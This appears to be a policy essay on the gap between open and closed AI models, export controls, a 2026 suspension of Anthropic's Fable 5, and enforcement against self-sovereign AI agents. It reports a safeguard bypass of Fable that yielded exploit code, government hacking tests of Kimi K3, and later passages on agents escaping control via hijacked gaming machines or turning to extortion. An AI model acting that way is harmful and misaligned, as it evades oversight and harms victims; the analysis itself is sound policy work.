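Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. A developer can tune a model to questions that anyone can read, and Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate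 of the gap would give eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Artificial Analysis found something similar when it changed its index in October. The gap between open and closed models rose from 3 points to 12 in the new version, 60% of which is based on private questions or answers. The company also replaced or removed several benchmarks, so the private material may not explain the whole increase. The open model in that comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody outside Moonshot could download yet. The gap was even wider for models that people could download.

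Percentages are the hardest to interpret. If two students score 94% and 100% on an easy exam, it's hard to tell from the 6-point difference how long the weaker one needs to catch up. The Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Artificial Analysis's results for the same month are much less favorable to China.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average for general capabilities was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and has since grown slightly. In hacking, however, AISI found that the lag had fallen to between four and seven months. Neither organisation can test models that companies keep private, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

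### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 persuaded many people that the gap had almost disappeared. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site that compares models, and beat even the newest American models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June, so by the text ranking Moonshot was only weeks behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He said K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

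Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model was at least four months behind and guessed six. Moonshot had reported every score at the model's maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) than its American rivals use in similar tests. He added that AI now improves more in a month than it used to, so a shorter lag can still mean a large difference in ability.

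K3 was also not as cheap as some early reactions suggested. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* puts the cost of a typical task at about $0.94, roughly half that of Opus 4.8 but close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model, cost $0.31 a task.

K3 did much worse in the British and American governments' tests of hacking ability. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for any of the 41 software flaws in ExploitBench. The best models managed this for 20 flaws on average. On a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step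 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 initial access, so this is weak evidence that it could attack a well-run bank. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Many small businesses have systems like that.

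Moonshot has not published how much compute it used to train K3. The model's size is a poor guide to this, because K3 is a "mixture of experts". It contains 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses the equivalent of only 16 for each token. Such a model can have trillions of weights and still take fairly little compute to train.

Epoch AI estimates that training the earlier Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

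### What followers get from the leaders

A developer with an eleventh of the compute should not be able to catch up so quickly unless it has much better methods or outside help. American officials emphasise outside help. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee went further, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models and that American firms are helping supply the training data.

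Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and fraudulent accounts would be a way around that rule.

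Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and each side has an interest in its answer. Washington wants to justify restrictions, and people close to the Chinese firms would naturally prefer to credit their engineers.

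The evidence from K3 is mixed. Moonshot had at most about six weeks to distill Fable 5 before K3 came out, which supports Lambert's doubts, but it could have used older Claude models. Mowshowitz judged K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training, when a developer teaches a model to do useful work, than in the huge initial training run. Distillation would produce that pattern, because a stronger model's answers are most useful in post-training. A shortage of chips would produce it too, because it would hurt the initial run most.

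The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusation. A model that learns from another model's answers will learn little about tasks the other refuses to do, and American services refuse many hacking requests. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

GLM-5.3 is a better test of whether copying explains such advances. Only trusted defenders could use Mythos Preview, so Zhipu could hardly have collected its answers in bulk. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking skill within about five months. Zhipu may have distilled other American models for general programming ability, on which hacking depends, but it must have achieved at least the last part of the advance largely by its own methods. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain everything, at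 least for hacking, the capability that most worries governments.

Chips are another form of dependence. MiniMax's December post on its M4 model, *The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints*, describes persistent shortages of compute and the fast memory that AI chips need. The company designed M4 to run on several kinds of chip at once, including Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip business. It says M4 on the Huawei chip handles three times as much text as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's most advanced chip, although the Huawei chip has 13% of the computing power.

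That comparison mixes two different models, so it shows the efficiency of M4's design more than the quality of Huawei's chips. It also concerns running a finished model, not training one, and the company does not claim to have trained M4 entirely on Chinese hardware. Still, a leading Chinese developer can now do a substantial part of its work on chips that the US government doesn't control. M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 points below the leader in October.

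A rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the compute involved. Training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token of text. M4 uses 66 billion weights at a time. If MiniMax trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the initial run took

6 × (66 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. If the assumption is roughly right, chip restrictions have kept Chinese training runs small, but a small run in 2026 produces a far better model than GPT-4.

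### How long a small budget delays a follower

Training gets cheaper as researchers find better methods and chips improve. This eventually brings a capability within reach of poorer developers even if they copy nothing. If a capability costs *C* to train today, a follower has a budget *B*, and the cost falls *r*-fold each year, the follower has to wait

*T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*) years

In a hypothetical case, the capability costs $100 million to build and a follower country has $5 million. The cost must fall 20-fold before the follower can afford it. That takes about 2.7 years if the cost falls 3-fold each year, and about 1.3 years if it falls 10-fold each year.

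The real rate is uncertain, but two comparisons suggest it is close to the slower figure. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in early 2023. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ at the end of 2024 and scored higher. The compute needed had therefore fallen at least 6.4-fold in 1.8 years, or at least 2.8-fold a year. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier.

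| Yearly fall in training cost | Basis | Wait for a follower with a twentieth of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Moonshot, K2 to K3 | 3.3 years |
| 2.8-fold | GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | Invented | 1.3 years |

The first two rows probably overstate the wait. DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4, so a model that only equalled GPT-4 would have needed less compute. Mistral's 2024 model, which scored about the same as the weaker version of GPT-4, implies that the compute needed fell roughly 7.5-fold a year, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of the Mistral model's compute speculative. Cheaper chips shorten the wait further. But these figures leave out the salaries, data and failed experiments that a follower also has to pay for.

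Moonshot came close to matching GPT-5 much sooner than the formula predicts. Its K2.5 model had about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, so if general progress in training cuts the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, Moonshot should have taken about 2.4 years to match it. It came very close in less than six months. Some of the difference may come from a bad estimate of GPT-5's compute, or from OpenAI wasting compute because it had plenty. Followers also learn which ideas work from published research and the leaders' products, and they may distill the leaders' answers.

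### What a ban on the leaders could delay

Suppose the United States stopped its leading developers from training a model with some dangerous new ability. Without the ban, they would have it at once and a Chinese open-weight developer would follow after a lag *L*, probably four to eight months. With the ban, the Chinese developer would get there at some later time *F*, without an American model to learn from. The ban would delay the first appearance of the ability anywhere by *F*, and its general availability by

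*F* − *L*

If the follower never needed the leader, *F* equals *L*. The ability would then first appear four to eight months later than it would without a ban, but criminals could download it on the same day either way. The ban would also take away the months when only closed models had the ability, which defenders could have used to prepare.

If the follower depended on the leader for everything except the general fall in costs, *F* might be about 2.4 years, which is the formula's result for K2.5. The ban would then delay general availability by nearly two years. The delay could be longer, because American companies also do much of the research that makes training cheaper.

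The delay is probably nearer the lower end, a matter of months. Zhipu's hacking results and MiniMax's use of Chinese chips suggest that the leading Chinese developers can do a great deal on their own. They still rely partly on the United States, since restrictions on distillation and overseas data centres have delayed models such as GLM-5.5. But a government could get much of the delay from those restrictions without a ban that requires American companies to stop training.

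Narrower bans would achieve less. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop Chinese releases, and a ban on developers would not delay people who modify or run models that are already public.

A ban on both American and Chinese developers would need an agreement between the two governments. The next developers in line would be in countries such as France, South Korea and the UAE. If they had a twentieth of the leaders' money, the calculation suggests they would have to wait up to about three years to build something the leaders could have built at once. They could shorten that wait by starting from models that are already public.

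A ban could also give more countries a reason to develop the capability. In 2026, Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. According to Stanford FSI, other governments worried less about what the model could do than about an American "kill switch" over technology they used, and the episode strengthened the argument for building their own.

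## What enforcement can reach once weights are public

A government enforces a ban through people and companies it can punish, such as chipmakers, developers and cloud companies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can run the model without most of those people and companies. The US government got one closed model from June 2026 withdrawn worldwide within hours. No government can now withdraw another model from that month, because its weights became public three days after its launch.

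### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted defenders. Amazon's researchers found a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards, which led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

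Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

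On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled the models. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, warn agencies quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside compute for government research.

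Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests support the point about availability, since every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but if it is right, the order did not keep anyone from that exploit.

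The order still gave the government a strong bargaining position. In less than three weeks, the government obtained new safeguards and a promise of early access, so it may have lifted the controls because it had what it wanted.

### GLM-5.2 arrives the next day

On 13 June Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Until then, GLM-5.2 was as easy to withdraw as Fable, because the Chinese government could have told Z.ai to switch it off.

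By 17 June, nine companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. If Beijing had intervened then, Z.ai could have closed its own service and deleted its uploads, but the other hosts would still have had their copies.

The American order can hardly have caused the release of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai released it less than a day after the order and a model with 753 billion weights takes months to train and test. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, describe the model as the market's reply to the order and say the timing was no coincidence. The order could have influenced the advertising, which promised "no regional limits" according to SemiAnalysis, and perhaps the exact release date.

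### Did customers switch?

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to each developer's models in June. These are its weekly figures for some of the largest:

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
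| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The figures don't establish the analysis's conclusion that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, but MiniMax, whose models no order had affected, lost 4.3. GLM's new users may therefore have come largely from other Chinese models. The zeros for GLM are also wrong, because the analysis's own daily figures for an older GLM model work out to about 1.3% of traffic in the week of the order.

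The starting point also matters because Anthropic's second week included the launch of Fable, which brought in curious users. Total traffic was growing, and Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from about 4.6 trillion in the week before the launch. OpenRouter's customers can also change models easily, so they are a poor guide to how a bank or hospital with a long contract would behave.

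Spending data suggest that the loss was brief. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Fable sold less well than expected, but the analysts and investors Hammond spoke to blamed its price much more than political risk. Anthropic still thinks the government could do something similar again, and told prospective shareholders so in a filing described in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026).

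### What export law covers

Export controls are federal rules on moving goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, one of its faster tools. It uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that the company now needs a licence for a particular export.

It is unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send prompts and get answers but never receive the model's weights or code. The department's earlier guidance treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said that potential access alone doesn't release a technology. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules already let companies give foreign nationals in the United States a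 program's machine-readable form, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. One company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Handing someone the weights fits the legal definition much better, since the weights are the technology. But the regulations exempt software that its developer has made freely available to the public. So export law has the most control over a model's weights just before the developer publishes them, and loses that control once they are published.

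The Biden administration kept the exemption for published weights in January 2025, when it issued the first American export control on model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. They also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, reasoning that an adversary would use the open model instead. Each better open model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

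The Commerce Department moved to rescind the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying. Even without its exemptions, the rule would have missed some very capable models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were both trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold.

Congress could try to require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights, but a developer might argue that this violates the First Amendment. In disputes over encryption in the 1990s, courts accepted that source code can be protected speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech. Researchers publish and study weights, as they do source code, but nobody writes the numbers by hand or reads them as a message, and most people who download them just want to run the model.

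Vagle argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required the government to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a judge and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's leaked bill has some of these protections, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court to block a model. Critics consider this requirement a weakness, but it might help the law survive a legal challenge.

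A ban on importing Chinese weights has a different legal problem because the president's emergency economic powers don't extend to "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Congress could pass a new law that avoids the exception, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) notes that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The best candidates are physical, because running a model takes hardware even when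 its weights are freely available.

### Eight places to enforce a ban

A model passes through many hands between the chip factory and the person who uses it. A state could intervene at any of these points:

| Point | What a ban can stop | What gets past it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Open sales of advanced chips | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, Chinese chips | Chipmakers and their foreign customers |
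| Training runs | Very large runs in known data centres | Small runs, fine-tuning, runs abroad | Developers and data centres |
| Publication | New releases under that government's law | Foreign releases, leaks, earlier models | Developers, and users of their free models |
| Download sites | Easy public downloads | Foreign sites, file-sharing, private copies | The sites, researchers, hobbyists |
| Cloud hosts | Ready-made access to a named model | Foreign hosts, renamed models, copies on rented servers | Hosts and start-ups |
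| Business users | Open use by lawful companies | Concealed use, criminals | Companies that have to switch |
| Payment services | Card and bank payments to banned hosts | Cryptocurrency, borrowed accounts | Banks, and customers they block by mistake |
| Private machines | Use by people the police already suspect | Almost all other use | Anyone the police search |

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines that make chips, and later extended the controls to remote computing, according to American Action Forum. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that such controls delay China's ability to train and run frontier models and give the United States time to deploy its own AI. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that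 they can delay China but doesn't think they can secure a lasting American lead.

Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between the two countries narrowed while the controls were in force. But it might have narrowed faster without them, and MiniMax still complains of a compute shortage. A better argument against relying on chip controls is that developers need less computing power for the same result. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes a growing share of AI progress to efficient algorithms and model design.

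Smuggling weakens the controls further. Traders buy chips through companies in third countries and ship them on to China. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records.

Even the lower figure could matter. MiniMax's M4 may have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs

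(1.2 × 10²⁵) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 3,900 chips for 90 days. The developer would have to gather them in one place and connect them well, which is harder than buying the same number in small lots. But a customs service that caught nine out of ten smuggled chips could still let through enough for several such runs, if smugglers sent 140,000.

This check would not cover Chinese chips. Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips without any from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5 ban*. When the US government allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government discouraged its developers from buying it so that they would use domestic chips, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. The leverage the United States has left is over chipmaking equipment, where Just Security finds that controls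 still cause meaningful costs and delays.

**Training runs.** A government could require data centres to report any customer who trains a very large model. The largest runs are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But the hypothetical run with 3,900 chips would draw only five or six megawatts, which is modest for a data centre. A reporting threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a lot of ordinary research. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than that, so nobody could set a useful threshold for it.

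**Publication** is the last point at which one decision covers every copy, and that decision belongs to the developer and its government. Observers have speculated since January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to keep their best models closed, but the open releases have continued (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

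China's government already screens AI models for public use, and companies had registered more than 700 under that system by the end of 2025. The government could add a check on publishing weights. The US government would need a new law to do the same, and would probably have to defend it in court.

**Download sites.** Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy disagrees because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon and Google, and American law can reach all of these. He compares a ban to copyright law, which deters many people even though pirated films remain available.

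The largest models can take hours rather than minutes to download. GLM-5.2's full files take up 1.51 terabytes, so downloading them over a gigabit connection takes more than three hours. But a ban a week after publication would still come far too late to eliminate every copy. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests couldn't remove them from the internet.

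MacCarthy is right that a ban would deter ordinary companies and some casual criminals. But a competent criminal needs only one working copy, and MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore sites and users. He wants China's help reaching them. Export controls on downloads would also require sites to check everyone's identity, which Just Security argues would destroy open access without doing much about domestic misuse.

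A cloud company knows which models it offers under its own name, so a ban on offering GLM-5.2 would be fairly easy to enforce within one country. It is much harder to know what a customer runs on a rented server. The customer can load a renamed copy, and unless the company inspects the files, it can see little more than that the chips are in use. It could check the customer's identity instead. Since the Fable order, companies that offer or use advanced models may have to consider checking users' nationality as well, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

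A hosting ban would make lawful customers pay more. Most hosts charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.2 uses more tokens. On one benchmark, it used about 42,000 per task and GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so output cost about 18 cents a task with GLM-5.2 and about 48 cents with GPT-5.5. Customers who had to switch to GPT-5.5 would therefore pay between two and three times as much for output.

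**Business users.** A government can audit contractors, punish false statements and make companies disclose their suppliers' models. These measures work best on large companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. They can protect businesses from dependence and insecure code, but they don't reach the criminals Amodei worries about.

**Payment services.** Banks and card companies can do little to stop people from copying weights, because downloading them is free. They can refuse to process payments to a banned host, and they can require a human to be responsible for every account. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can avoid banks, but it still needs a host that accepts its coins. Many hosts will want to exchange those coins for ordinary money, and regulated exchanges check their customers' identity. Some companies that issue digital dollars can also freeze them in a wallet.

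The American sanctions on Tornado Cash show the limits of enforcement against software without an owner. Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from, and its core runs as smart contracts that nobody can change. After the Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, some companies blocked funds linked to it, but the contracts kept running. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the unchangeable contracts weren't property that the Treasury could block, and the department lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

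Police with a warrant can seize a privately owned computer and search it for a banned model. They would need some other reason to suspect its owner, because someone who runs a model offline sends nothing to a provider. A law against possession might let prosecutors add a charge after police catch a hacker. To find people who merely keep a copy, police would have to search a great many computers whose owners have done nothing harmful.

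### Why agents need someone's servers

Agents are easier to control than most software because large models need a great deal of memory. A capable self-sovereign agent consists of a small program that holds its keys, instructions and records, and a large model that determines its actions. Although the program can move to another country in seconds, the model needs expensive machines wherever it runs.

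A rough minimum for those machines is

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often store each weight in two bytes. Users can compress a model to about half a byte per weight, with some loss of quality. The table is based on models compressed this way and graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. It leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running.

| Model | Weights | Memory needed | Top gaming cards needed |
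|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | About 380 GB | 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | About 14 GB | 1 |

An agent that uses GLM-5.2 therefore has to rent servers or pay a hosting company for answers. Either supplier can refuse its business, and the agent has to keep paying. Suppose it reads 20 million tokens and writes a million each day. At $1.40 per million for input and $4.40 for output, its daily bill is

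20 × $1.40 + 1 × $4.40 = $32.40

or about $227 a week. The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues cite earned about $200 a week, so it would already lose money. If a ban closed every host of open models and the agent had to buy the same number of tokens from GPT-5.5, it would pay $910 a week. Real bills may be lower, because providers often give discounts on repeated text and GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens. Still, a government could bankrupt many agents without finding them, simply by making compute more expensive for customers that can't name a responsible human.

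This works only if the agent can't find another supplier. GLM-5.2 had nine suppliers on OpenRouter the day after publication, and a host in another country has no duty to obey an American ban. Volunteers in the networks Hu and Rong describe could also supply graphics chips without knowing what runs on them. But splitting a large model across many distant computers slows it down, because the machines have to exchange data for every token. The most capable agents will probably use data centres instead, and governments know where most of those are.

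Smaller models weaken this hold. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models already run on a personal device, and Willison (2026) had the Qwen model in the table running on his laptop by November. An agent with a model that size could run on an ordinary computer. It could also spread to hijacked gaming machines, where the owner would pay for the electricity and the agent would need no hosting account.

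Epoch AI found that models that run on a single consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within about a year, which roughly limits how long states can control any particular ability. By the summer of 2027, a model about as capable as GLM-5.2 may fit on one gaming card. It may be worse at long jobs than its benchmark scores suggest, and an agent's income depends on long jobs. The newest and most capable models will still need servers, so states can keep some control over the strongest agents while losing it over agents built on last year's models.

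## Whether prohibition pushes agents and users into crime

An agent that has to pay for its computing can go bankrupt, which gives governments a way to stop it. But Dean Ball argues that if a ban bars self-sovereign agents from all lawful work, only those that earn money from crime will keep running.

Ball suggests in Hyperdimensional that an agent without a sponsor might take small jobs on sites such as Upwork, an online market for freelancers. He expects many agents to bid for this work, pushing the price down until it barely covers their computing costs. Crime sometimes pays much better. Besides ordinary hacking and theft, he imagines agents searching public and stolen data for affairs and other secrets they could use to extort people. A total ban would take away the freelance work, but agents could still make money from extortion.

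He doesn't claim to know how many agents would turn to crime without a ban. He thinks that depends partly on the incentives that laws and institutions give them.

A ban could raise the share of agents that are criminal in two ways. Some lawful agents might turn to crime, or they might run out of money and stop operating. Only the first adds to the number of criminal agents, unless existing criminal agents make more copies of themselves once their lawful competitors are gone.

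### Agents and human users

A ban on models would displace people differently. Suppose the United States made it illegal to use GLM-5.3. Most companies would switch to a lawful model. A hobbyist might keep an old copy, rent a server abroad or download the weights from an unofficial site, where someone could have tampered with them. He would be breaking the law, but unlike an agent that turns from writing code to fraud, he would not be taking money from victims.

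Ball's argument requires that a ban cause further crimes against other people, not just violations of the ban itself. Evidence that people evade bans therefore doesn't establish his claim.

It also applies only to agents that no human controls. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a cryptocurrency wallet alone doesn't free an agent from human control. If an agent has an operator, a ban applies to the operator, who can close the business and do something else.

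### A model of the effect

Some invented numbers show when a ban would backfire. Suppose there are 1,000 self-sovereign agents, of which 700 earn their living lawfully and 300 by crime. The government bans them all. Of the lawful agents, 20% turn to crime and the rest shut down. The number of criminal agents is now

300 + 0.2 × 700 = 440

If the police then remove 20% of the criminal agents, 352 remain, which is more than before the ban. If they remove 40%, 264 remain, which is fewer. The break-even share *e* is the one that brings the number back to 300:

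440 × (1 − *e*) = 300

*e* = 140/440 ≈ 32%

The result depends heavily on how many lawful agents turn to crime.

| Lawful agents that turn to crime | Criminal agents after the ban | Share the police must remove to get back to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 335 | 10% |
| 20% | 440 | 32% |
| 50% | 650 | 54% |

These break-even figures are too favorable to the ban, because the police would catch some criminal agents without it. If they removed 20% of the original 300 without a ban, 240 would be left. With the ban, they would have to remove more than 45% of the 440 to leave fewer than 240.

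A ban could also make the police more effective, because they could close an agent's account by showing that it has no owner instead of having to show that it committed fraud. Some of the 140 might have turned to crime even without a ban, for instance because their clients left, and the ban isn't responsible for those.

The total number of agents falls from 1,000 to 352 even if the police remove only 20% of the criminals. A government might accept 52 more criminals in exchange for that reduction if it mainly feared agents copying themselves out of control, but it would not if it mainly feared fraud, unless the new criminals were ineffective at fraud.

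Nobody has measured what share of self-sovereign agents would earn money legally, how many a ban would push into crime, how many the police could remove, or how much harm each agent would do. The best available evidence comes from bans on other things.

### Alcohol

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, though drinking it remained legal (The Conversation). Illegal markets have no reliable sales figures, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to between 60% and 70% within several years. It stayed at that level immediately after repeal and returned to roughly its old level over about the next decade.

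By these estimates, Prohibition cut drinking by at least 30% even in its later years. It also moved most of the market from legal sellers to illegal ones.

Later studies found a smaller effect on drinking. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect and may have increased consumption. One explanation he offers is that illegal sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply, so prices didn't rise much. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared states' death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, and found that state prohibitions had little effect. But cirrhosis can take decades to develop, so it is a poor measure of how quickly drinking recovers.

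The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that drinking was already falling before the ban and that Americans spent more on alcohol during it. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues instead that Prohibition held drinking down long after repeal, and that it can't have created organised crime, because organised crime outlived it. That last argument doesn't settle much, since gangs that grew rich from alcohol could easily have moved into other businesses afterwards.

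The evidence most relevant to Ball's argument concerns violence. The economist Emily Owens (2011) compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that murder rates did not rise when the bans began. The national homicide rate did rise in the 1920s, and critics of Prohibition often blame the ban, but Owens attributes the increase mainly to changes in the population.

### Drugs

Ball cites the War on Drugs as an example but gives no figures. Two American cases show that the outcome of prohibition depends heavily on what users can switch to.

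In 1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price tripled and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. As producers found other suppliers, the price returned to normal within four months, and admissions nearly returned to their earlier level within eighteen. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially in the meantime.

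In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, made the pill harder to abuse, and many users switched to heroin. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) estimated that each death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. The change cut off a supply of easily abused pills, as a ban would, although the drug stayed legal.

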